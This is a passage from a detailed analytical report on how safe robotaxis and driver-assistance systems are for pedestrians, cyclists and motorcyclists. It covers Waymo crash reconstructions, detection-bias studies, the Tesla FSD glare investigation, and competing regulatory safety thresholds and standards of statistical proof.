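3. Start the clock when the surprising event begins. The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road, and is longer when the danger develops gradually.
4. After that time, simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result.
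5. If there is still a collision, use the impact speed to estimate the risk of serious injury.

The model overstates how well people drive because it assumes a driver who never looks away and always chooses the best manoeuvre. Kusano and colleagues say no real driver population meets the first of these standards. Waymo also uses a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. In its pre-release tests, Waymo counts a collision with a child as serious if the predicted risk of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian.

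Other assumptions favour the robotaxi. The model driver responds only after the surprise begins, and when it begins is a matter of judgement. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear event from which to time a response. More importantly, a model driver who starts at the robotaxi's speed can't have slowed down beforehand.

Koopman's main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that children appearing between vehicles are a normal part of a school drop-off, so a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

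Waymo's own numbers make it possible to test how much speed mattered. With steady braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares:

slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph: 17² − 6² = 253

stopping from 15 mph: 15² = 225

If the car had begun braking at the same place from 15 mph, and braked just as hard, it would therefore have stopped just before it reached the girl. The margin is small, the speeds are approximate, and she might still have run into the stopped car. Even so, driving 2 mph slower could have turned the collision into a near miss.

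By the same arithmetic, the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to braking about a quarter to a third of a second earlier, at a typical emergency deceleration of 7 to 8 metres per second squared. This is a real advantage for Waymo, since an impact at 14 mph is far more dangerous to a child than one at 6 mph. But a human driver with a one-second response time would have hit the girl at 14 mph only if they approached at 17 mph, and could have stopped in time from about 13 mph. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible for a driver who approached at the robotaxi's speed, but it doesn't show that a careful driver would have hit the girl.

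Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) also applied this approach to reconstructed fatal crashes. The NIEON model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. These results measure responses to other people's surprising actions, so they provide little evidence of how well either one anticipates danger.

A newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), could address that gap. Waymo (2026) introduced it in June. It simulates a driver who keeps updating beliefs about what others might do and may slow down before a conflict begins. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine it. An earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as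 a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), tested the model in three kinds of scenario. Running the model on the Santa Monica crash, starting well before the girl appeared, would be a fairer test of Waymo's claim.

A crash-rate table would count this crash as one pedestrian injury at either 6 or 14 mph, so it would not reflect the benefit of Waymo's braking. It also would not show whether the car should have been going more slowly. Some risky behaviour around children, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus, doesn't appear in a crash table unless the car hits someone. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

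### Cyclists: who hit whom

Teoh and colleagues found 20 police-reportable collisions between driverless or supervised test vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people on scooters and similar devices. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 3. In the rest, the other person ran into the automated vehicle or the crash involved several vehicles.

One reason is that these vehicles are often stopped or moving slowly when they crash. In 61 of the 159 police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the automated vehicle had stopped, and in another 29 it was travelling at 5 mph or less. A cyclist can ride into a stopped car, or another driver can push a cyclist or a bicycle against it.

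An automated vehicle can be responsible for a crash even when it is the one struck. The researchers judged that it was the main or a possible main contributor in five of the crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, although it was the striking vehicle in at most three. It may therefore have caused at least two crashes in which it did not strike anyone. For example, a car that turns across a bike lane and stops can leave a cyclist no time to avoid hitting it. The study also gives no comparable figure for human drivers, so 3 out of 20 isn't evidence that robotaxis strike cyclists less often than people do.

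Better anticipation might have prevented some crashes, while the robotaxi could have done little about others. In February 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco waited at an intersection for a large truck to pass, then moved off and hit a cyclist who had been riding behind the truck. Waymo said that its car braked heavily once the cyclist was fully visible. The cyclist had minor scratches. As in Santa Monica, the question is how cautiously a car should move when a large vehicle could be hiding someone.

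A very different crash happened in Miami Beach in July 2026. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA. At 8:56 p.m., the robotaxi was moving slowly, yielding to a pedestrian walking in the parking lane. A car pulled out from the opposite curb, and the robotaxi stopped. The car then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, throwing the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The account mentions contact between the Waymo and the bicycle, but none between the Waymo and the rider.

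The robotaxi had even less influence on a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes how a human driver hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and then hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, but the robotaxi did not touch them.

Both crashes could enter Waymo's count of serious injuries, because the company counts the worst injury to anyone in the crash sequence. That count stood at three in June 2026. Both crashes happened in a single month after that, and they would raise the count to five if the police grade both injuries as serious. A group table would not show that human drivers started both crashes, but both belong in the count because the human benchmark includes crashes that other people started.

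At the other end of the range are cyclists hurt by a passenger's opening door, whom the counting rules can leave out altogether.

### Tests of pedestrian detection

Investigations show how a system failed one person, while controlled tests can show whether it is more likely to fail particular groups, such as children, people with dark skin or people walking at night. Most of the public evidence comes from driver assistance or research software, not from robotaxis.

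In January 2025, IIHS published a test of automatic braking in three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Researchers drove them at 25 mph in the dark towards a dummy crossing the road, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, while the Subaru hit it once. When the dummy wore the reflective strips that road workers use, the Honda didn't slow. Clothing that helps human drivers see a person can therefore fail to help an automatic braking system, and may even make it work less well.

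In a study released in 2023 and later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors from published research on 8,311 street images and labelled the people in them by age, sex and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. In the first version of the study, it was also about 7.5 points higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. The result for children is firmer, because the researchers had about 20,000 age labels but only about 3,500 for skin tone.

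*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found a gap of about 5 points between the detection of pedestrians with lighter skin and those with darker skin in images from a large American driving dataset. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for the time of day and for people who were partly hidden.

These percentages can't be converted into crash risks. A detector that misses a child in one photograph may detect the same child in the next video frame. Companies also don't say whether their cars use any of the detectors in these studies. In addition to cameras, Waymo's cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both send out their own signal, so they depend much less than cameras on street lighting or contrast between a person and the background. Children are still harder to detect with any sensor because they are smaller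 and parked cars hide them more easily.

In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system were in 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no detectable difference on dark roads without street lights.

Waymo's rate ratio for pedestrians can't show whether its cars have a similar gap, because it is based on only seven injury crashes, too few to divide by age and lighting, let alone skin tone. Tests with dummies of different sizes and clothing, repeated in daylight and darkness, could reveal a gap long before crash data do.

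### Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA has also investigated whether a driver assistance system detects when visibility is poor. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

The pedestrian was Johna Story, 71, who died in November 2023 near Rimrock, Arizona. She had stopped on an interstate highway after an earlier crash and was helping at the scene when a Tesla Model Y hit her. The sun was low and shining towards the approaching drivers.

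NHTSA set out to examine whether FSD can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The appropriate response is usually to slow down. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 65 mph needs about 104 metres to stop. If glare prevents the system from recognising a person more than 50 metres away, the car can stop in time only at about 40 mph or less. At 65 mph, safety depends on the road being clear or on the driver, who faces the same glare, reacting in time.

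Tesla's newer cars rely on cameras without radar or lidar, so glare is a particular concern. But the four crashes can't show whether FSD is worse than human drivers in these conditions, because nobody has published how far Teslas drive on FSD in glare or fog. Human drivers crash in glare too, as in the earlier crash at the same place.

Tesla's safety statistics are unlikely to show whether low sun makes its system more dangerous to pedestrians. Its count of major collisions would miss most pedestrian deaths, and the company doesn't separate its crash rates by visibility. A fault confined to a few minutes of low sun would barely change the average, even if it greatly increased the danger to anyone in the road.

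## Setting a safety threshold

Investigations can reveal a fault, but a regulator still has to decide whether a system is safe enough for public roads. To do so, it needs a limit on the harm the system may cause and a standard of proof for showing that the system stays within that limit. Lawmakers, ethics bodies and safety advocates have proposed five main kinds of limit, and the same vehicle can meet one but fail another.

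### Fewer deaths overall than human drivers

The simplest threshold for allowing a system is an overall rate ratio below 1. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry took this position in 2017, holding that the state should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks. EU law on driverless vehicles has a similar test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk", for occupants and other road users together, above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

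The argument for this threshold is that it counts every death equally. System B, a hypothetical system that cuts total deaths but raises motorcyclists' risk by half, causes 2.8 deaths per billion miles, compared with 10 for human drivers. A regulator who rejects System B accepts 7.2 more deaths for every billion miles that people drive instead.

One objection is that the average driver is a low standard. Koopman (2023) told a US House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that the average of about one death per 100 million miles includes drunk, distracted and unbelted people in old cars on poorly designed roads. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* makes the same complaint about the favourable IIHS results. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, wants the threshold set above the safety level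 in recent crash data for the same service and area. It argues that automated driving should help the EU meet its road safety targets instead of preserving the status quo.

Supporters can reply that the average is only an entry condition, and that a system can keep improving after it passes. That doesn't address the other objection, that the total can fall while one group's risk rises, as with System B.

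### As safe as a careful and competent driver

Great Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The draft principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, the lowest level the Act allows.

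The government's legal advisers, the Law Commissions, had earlier consulted on three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who is never at fault in a crash, and the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When a later consultation proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

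The main argument for this standard is that society already expects every licensed driver to meet it. A drunk driver can't defend a crash by pointing out that the national average includes drunk drivers. The department also argues that a higher standard would have no agreed definition, go beyond international rules and delay the safety benefits.

Nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, so the department proposes to judge how a vehicle behaves, using ten principles that include anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark would be a driver skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

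The British approach assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers overall. That may be wrong, because software can make mistakes that people almost never make. For example, a Cruise robotaxi drove on with a person trapped underneath it, which a driving examiner has no reason to test for in a human candidate.

The Act requires the government to check results later by monitoring the vehicles and publishing a report each year. Koopman also proposes that a "computer driver" owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. A court could apply that standard to a single crash without knowing anyone's crash rate, but only after someone had been hurt.

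The careful-driver standard doesn't by itself protect each group. If careful drivers caused 5 deaths per billion miles, half as many as average drivers, System B would still pass with 2.8.

### The no-group-worse-off rule

Under the no-group-worse-off rule, the rate ratio for every group must be 1 or lower. An independent expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended this rule in 2020. The experts said that the vehicles should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, and that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should end up at greater risk.

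The British draft comes close to the same rule, but its wording is ambiguous. Principle 6 says that vehicles should improve road safety for all while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Read literally, this permits a proportionate increase, perhaps one judged against the benefit for others. System B's manufacturer could argue that half an extra motorcyclist death per billion miles is proportionate to 7.7 fewer deaths among other people. The department explains the principle more strictly, writing that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Replacing "any disproportionate increase" with "any increase" would remove the conflict.

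The rule's main advantage is that it prevents a company from offsetting harm to one group with benefits to another. It also gives manufacturers a commercial reason to protect motorcyclists, because they can't sell a system that leaves motorcyclists worse off. Demand alone provides little incentive, since buyers and passengers have a reason to pay for their own protection but few will pay more for a car that is better at detecting motorcycles.

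A drawback of the rule is that it rejects System B even though the system prevents 72% of deaths. Advocates can answer that System B could pass later without being perfect, since its motorcyclist deaths would only need to fall from 1.5 to 1.0 per billion miles.

Deciding what counts as a group is harder. If regulators divide road users into enough groups by age, disability, clothing and neighbourhood, almost any system will be less safe than human drivers for at least one of them. Principle 7 of the British draft names children, older adults and disabled people as well as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but crash data rarely allow a separate human benchmark for disabled people. A workable rule would name a few groups in advance, use crash data to assess the system's safety for each, and use track tests for people whom the data don't identify.

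### An equal or larger improvement for the most vulnerable

A more ambitious threshold requires automated vehicles to benefit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at least as much as people in cars. The 2020 expert group supported this aim, but not as a numerical test. It recommended that automated vehicles help to redress inequalities in vulnerability, and that they adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users instead of relying on those people to adapt.

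The argument is that motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians already face the most danger, and that automation could increase their share of deaths. System A, a hypothetical system that makes every group safer, would raise pedestrians and motorcyclists' share of deaths from 30% to 61%.

As a condition of approval, however, the requirement can favour a worse system. A system that halved deaths in every group would meet it, while System A would fail despite being just as safe for motorcyclists and safer for everyone else. Choosing the first system would mean more pedestrian deaths, even though the requirement is meant to protect vulnerable people.

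Supporters can avoid this result by treating equal improvement as a goal, not a condition of entry. A regulator could admit System A and then expect its developer to concentrate on motorcycles, where the system has improved least.

Under EU law, a driverless vehicle in an emergency must not prioritise protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it, and its strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable those people are. These rules cover decisions in individual emergencies, so a vehicle could satisfy both and still have a higher rate of crashes with motorcyclists than human drivers do, for instance because it detects motorcycles late.

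### A limit on deaths per hour or mile

An absolute limit doesn't depend on how well people drive. For example, a footnote in the EU regulation suggests that manufacturers could use one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. The figure is based on EU crash data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. The criterion isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

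At an average speed of 30 mph, the limit equals one death per 300 million miles. The US rate is about 3.6 times the limit, and the British rate is about 1.4 times the limit. A fixed limit therefore stops a country with dangerous roads from using its poor record to justify a dangerous system.

A limit on deaths per hour becomes stricter per mile as speed rises. At 30 mph, the limit is one death per 300 million miles, and both invented systems pass, since System A causes one per 560 million miles and System B one per 360 million. At 40 mph, the limit becomes one death per 400 million miles, and System B fails even though its death rate per mile hasn't changed. A limit per mile would avoid this.

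Proving that a fleet meets the limit is a larger obstacle. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. The limit also combines all road users, so System B can meet it at city speeds. Regulators could set a separate limit for each group, but deaths within a group are rarer, so it would take even longer to show that a fleet met each limit.

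The EU regulation partly answers these objections by adding absolute limits that engineers can test on a track:

- At up to 60 km/h (37 mph), the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h.
- If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h (12 mph).

For comparison, the Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica slowed by about 11 mph, from 17 mph to just under 6. The regulation requires vehicles to detect motorcycles, but these crossing tests don't include them.

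### What the law requires in late 2026

Most of the binding rules compare the overall risk with some benchmark. The clearest protection for individual groups is in drafts and advisory documents.

| Law or official text | Status, December 2026 | Main threshold | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Advisory | Less harm than human driving | People uninvolved in creating the risk must not be sacrificed in a dilemma |
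| EU expert group, 2020 | Advisory | No category at greater risk | Named separately |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law; authorisation scheme still in preparation | Careful and competent driver, and better road safety overall | Not named in the two safety aims |
| UK draft safety principles | Consultation closed in September; due in Parliament in 2027 | Careful and competent driver, judged by behaviour | Named separately; no "disproportionate increase" for any group |
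| EU rules on driverless vehicles | In force | Overall risk no higher than in comparable manual driving | Separate tests for pedestrians and cyclists, but no limit on each group's risk |
| EU exemption test | In force | At least as safe as the rules being waived | Not named in the test |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting adoption | Competent and careful driver | An annex lists pedestrian and cyclist behaviours |
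| US federal rules | No standard for how a driverless system drives | None | None |
| California's 2018 deployment rules | Permit system | Manufacturer certifies that its vehicles are safe | No separate crash limit |

The department left a numerical target out of the British draft because British fleets will be too small for some years to show whether they met one. It also noted that police crash data for some areas are unreliable, and that crash counts arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. Principle 10 requires any comparison with human drivers to use comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. American results therefore can't settle whether a vehicle meets the British standard, although the department cites Waymo's as encouraging. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, gives the timetable for the draft.

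The draft UN regulation covers systems that do all the driving. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes its central principle: a system should match a competent and careful driver without creating unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles after deployment (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the text relies more on these processes than on pass-or-fail tests. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will become a regulation after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

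The United States takes part in a parallel UN agreement with its own version of the rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this version uses a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, and has no single numerical threshold. Koopman testified in 2023 that federal vehicle safety standards did not cover the computer driver. A paper that NHTSA submitted in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), still described "potential chapters" on subjects such as safety cases and work zones. None of the chapter titles refers to vulnerable road users. NHTSA can also exempt unconventional vehicles from existing standards, and one legal ground, an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of ordinary vehicles, is again a test of total safety.

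California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Its 2018 rules required a manufacturer seeking deployment to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied they were safe for the state's roads, but did not set a maximum crash rate.

Tesla's FSD doesn't comply with some UN rules on driver assistance, so Tesla needs an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. The article requires a manufacturer to show "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it wants waived. FSD must therefore be compared with a system that meets those requirements. Tesla's main collision studies instead compare it with manual driving. FSD could be safer than manual driving but less safe than a compliant version.

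Tesla has requested permission for FSD to exceed the speed limit it detects when surrounding traffic is faster. Tesla examined 708 European driving samples in which the system had exceeded the limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This is evidence that FSD drives like the average motorist, but a careful driver would obey the limit. The difference matters to pedestrians because their risk of death rises steeply with impact speed.

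By October the Netherlands and seven other countries had approved Tesla's FSD nationally, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that EU member states may vote on 15 December on recognising it across the bloc. In June ETSC noted that Sweden might object over speed limits, and also noted Reuters' report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

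### Moving risk onto people who did not choose it

The dispute over thresholds is largely about whether saving more lives can justify exposing some people to greater danger. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier presents two opposing comparisons with medical trials. A neurosurgeon argues that society should expand driverless cars quickly, just as doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. A forthcoming book counters that regulators would halt a drug trial that had caused as many deaths as automated vehicles have.

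The neurosurgeon is right that deaths alone aren't enough to reject a treatment. Doctors compare them with the deaths among patients who didn't receive it. But unlike patients in a trial, a motorcyclist next to a robotaxi hasn't agreed to take part.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled US road deaths under policies that allowed automated vehicles onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. The 10% policy saved more lives over the long term than the others in every combination of conditions they tried, in many cases more than half a million. This was because the vehicles replaced human driving sooner and continued to improve.

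The RAND comparison is strong evidence against waiting for near-perfect vehicles, but it doesn't apply directly to the no-group-worse-off rule, which a system can pass with modest results. It also concerns total deaths, so it can't show who would bear any added risk during the early years.

Suppose System B would replace 10 billion miles of human driving a year. Delaying it for a year to correct its handling of motorcycles would lead to 72 more deaths overall. If the correction turned it into System A, it would then save 10 riders a year, so the delay would take about seven years to save as many lives as it lost. That assumes the company would never have fixed the fault without the delay. If it would have fixed the fault soon after launch, waiting would only lose lives. The total number of lives saved is a strong case for approval, but five additional riders a year would die while the fault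 remained, and they are not the people the system would save.

Koopman argued in 2023 that automated vehicles should first do no harm to public safety while the technology matures. In later work, he and Widen object specifically to transferring risk onto vulnerable people. Riders and bystanders might have a special claim to protection from that added risk.

Consent is the most obvious consideration. A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride, unlike people outside the vehicle. Yet nobody individually consents to sharing the road with human drivers either. Motorcyclists choose an unusually dangerous vehicle, so consent gives them a weaker claim to protection than pedestrians, though choosing to ride among human drivers isn't agreement to a new source of danger.

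Since individual consent is impossible, the practical substitute is to give road users a say in the decision. The British Act requires the government to consult organisations that represent road users before it settles the principles. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors could extend one EU country's approval to all the others, while groups representing bystanders have no formal role.

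Who benefits also matters. System A benefits riders even if they don't use automation, whereas System B benefits passengers but puts riders at greater risk. Many riders also travel by car, so some would gain overall from System B, but a person who only rides or walks would get little in return for the added risk.

Reciprocity gives the strongest support to both groups. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people who impose more risk on others than others impose on them should compensate those they injure. Drivers of similar cars endanger one another about equally. A pedestrian poses almost no danger to a car's occupants, and a motorcyclist endangers them much less than the car endangers the motorcyclist. The German commission similarly wrote that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Its rule concerned unavoidable crashes, so applying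 it to System B's crash rates goes beyond what the commission wrote.

These reasons support a rule that automation must not make riders and pedestrians less safe. They don't require equal percentage improvements, because a rider whose risk falls by half has not been put in more danger to give someone else a larger gain.

### How the thresholds judge three systems

The table applies each threshold to the invented systems' deaths and to Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026. The careful-driver rows use the illustrative assumption that careful drivers harm half as many people as average drivers in every group.

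| Threshold | System A | System B | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than average drivers, overall | Pass (0.18) | Pass (0.28) | Pass (0.18) |
| As few as careful drivers, overall | Pass (0.36) | Pass (0.56) | Pass (0.36) |
| As few as careful drivers, every group | Borderline (motorcyclists 1.0) | Fail (motorcyclists 3.0) | Pass (highest 0.37) |
| No group worse off than with average drivers | Pass (highest 0.5) | Fail (motorcyclists 1.5) | Pass (highest 0.19) |
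| Vulnerable groups improve at least as much as others | Fail | Fail | Pedestrians and cyclists pass; motorcyclists too close to call |
| One death per 10 million hours, at 30 mph | Pass | Pass | Undecided |

System B passes every test of the total but fails every test of the groups, so whether it can be deployed depends on which kind of test is used.

Waymo's result for motorcyclists is inconclusive because the ratio is based on only eight crashes and is almost the same as the ratio for crashes that involve no motorcyclists, cyclists or pedestrians.

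Waymo's record on deaths is also too short to show whether its cars meet the absolute limit. If they had still been in only two fatal crashes after 271.3 million miles, the rate would be one per 136 million miles, which is above the limit of one per 300 million. But the limit would lie well inside the exact confidence interval, which runs from one per 38 million to one per 1.1 billion.

### How much proof to demand

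A threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. A regulator might accept a group estimate below 1, or require the upper end of its confidence interval to be below 1. An intermediate test, which medical researchers call non-inferiority, requires the upper end to be below a stated margin, such as 1.5. The most lenient rule blocks a system only if the lower end is above 1, meaning that the data show harm.

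| Standard of proof | Waymo's data, all three groups | IIHS data, pedestrians and motorcyclists | IIHS data, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate below 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Upper end below 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Upper end below 1.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lower end not above 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The IIHS study covered a fifth as many miles and used a lower human benchmark, so whether the same company's cars pass depends on the evidence and the standard of proof.

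Relying on the estimate is risky when crash counts are small. Suppose human drivers would have had 2.5 crashes with one group of road users, such as cyclists, as in the IIHS study. A system that halves that group's true risk would still have three or more crashes, and fail, about 13% of the time. A system that raises the risk by half would have two or fewer, and pass, about 28% of the time.

Requiring the upper end to lie below 1 prevents most of those false passes, but it can block a system that helps everyone. System A could show fewer deaths overall after roughly 0.6 billion miles, but it would need about 16 billion to show fewer motorcyclist deaths, because these are rare and it only halves them. Human drivers would kill about 160 people over that distance, compared with 29 for System A. Requiring proof before approval would lead to about 131 more deaths, including 8 motorcyclists, the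 people the requirement was meant to protect. The company also couldn't collect the evidence, since it would need approval to drive those miles.

Requiring a system to pass several group tests increases the chance that a good system fails. If a good system has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, its chance of passing all three is only 51%.

Combining the vulnerable groups would give larger counts but could again hide harm to one of them. System B causes 2.1 deaths per billion miles among pedestrians and motorcyclists together, compared with 3 under human driving. That is a ratio of 0.7, even though motorcyclists face 50% more risk under System B.

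Injury crashes are a better compromise because they are more frequent. With Waymo's motorcyclist benchmark, a fleet that halves the risk would need about 100 million miles to bring the upper end below 1, and about 37 million to bring it below 1.5. However, injury crashes may not predict deaths accurately, so regulators would still need track tests at higher speeds.

### Approving in stages

Staged approval allows a small number of vehicles onto the road on limited evidence, and more as the evidence improves. The EU's small-series scheme already limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that cap first for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In return, the car must avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in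 its path, a stricter rule than for other driverless vehicles.

A fleet capped at that size can produce useful evidence about motorcyclists' safety. If each of 1,500 robotaxis drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 75 million miles annually. At the benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes with motorcyclists over that distance. If the fleet had five or fewer, the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of its crash rate to the human rate would fall below 1.

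- A system with Waymo's motorcyclist ratio would succeed about 97% of the time.
- A system that halves the risk would succeed a little less than half the time, and would need to drive further.
- A system that raises the risk by half would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

The cap also limits the harm if the system proves dangerous. A system that raised motorcyclists' risk by half would cause about six additional injury crashes with riders during the year. At average US rates, the expected number of additional rider deaths would be about 0.04.

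A regulator could therefore apply the no-group-worse-off rule in increasingly strict stages. Track tests and simulations, including tests with motorcycles, would come before the first stage. The fleet could grow once the upper end for each group fell below 1.5, and operate without a cap once it fell below 1. If a group had too few crashes to judge, the fleet would expand more slowly, but it would not be removed if it was doing well by every other measure.

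ETSC made a similar argument about FSD. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports that ETSC asked other countries to wait for real-world safety evidence from Dutch roads and an open discussion at EU or UN level. The wait would be useful only if the Dutch data recorded what type of road user was hit.

Staged deployment does not solve the problem of consent, because people in the first cities bear the uncertain risks for everyone else. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by publishing the safety results for each group of road users before allowing the fleet to grow, and by giving local riders' and pedestrians' organisations a formal role in that decision.

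## Watching for a rise in risk after approval

Regulators approve a system based on miles it has already driven, which may provide very little evidence about its risk to motorcyclists. California requires 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before a company can apply to run a commercial robotaxi service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In Waymo's cities, the benchmark rate for human drivers is about one injury crash with a motorcyclist every 6.3 million miles. A system with ten times that crash rate would have a 92% chance of finishing a 50,000-mile phase without such a crash.

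Most of the evidence about motorcyclists therefore has to come after approval, while the software, the vehicles and the roads they use keep changing.

### Why approval evidence ages

Any software release can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. A release the next month made some of them drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo traced the behaviour to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

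A new vehicle model can have different sensors, blind spots, braking distances and front shape, even if it runs similar software. California has approved a new model, which Waymo has renamed the Ojai, for the company's driverless service.

The mix of road users a fleet encounters changes when it enters new cities. Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A fleet that expands to places where people ride motorcycles all year will encounter more of them per mile than its earlier record reflects.

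On freeways, robotaxis meet almost no pedestrians or cyclists, but they share lanes with motorcycles at speeds where a collision is much more likely to kill. Adding freeway miles can also hide a rise in risk on city streets. Suppose a fleet moves 30% of its city miles to freeways and hits no pedestrians there. If its risk to pedestrians per city mile rises by 40%, its pedestrian collisions per mile overall will still fall by 2% (0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98).

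### Giving old miles partial weight

Miles from established cities are still useful evidence in a new one, but they shouldn't count in full. Insurers face the same problem when they set prices. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a standard insurance method to 648 Waymo crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026 in four urban areas. Each city's own crash rate gets the weight

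weight = *m* / (*m* + *K*)

where *m* is the miles driven there. *K* is larger when rates fluctuate a lot within each city and smaller when they differ a lot between cities. The rest of the weight goes to the average for all the cities. Jang's results imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would count for half once the fleet had driven that far there.

Austin had 74 crashes in 7.3 million miles, or 10.15 per million, compared with 5.59 for the four cities together. Its own rate gets a weight of only 0.115:

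blended rate = 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 = 6.1 per million miles

An insurer might accept that estimate, but a safety regulator should be wary of it. At the average rate, Austin would have had about 41 crashes instead of 74, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. Austin's true rate may be lower than 10.15, because Jang estimated each city's miles from its share of Waymo's total to date, and a newer service probably has a larger share of recent miles than of the total. The regulator should still find out why the rate looks high before relying on an estimate that moves it toward the average.

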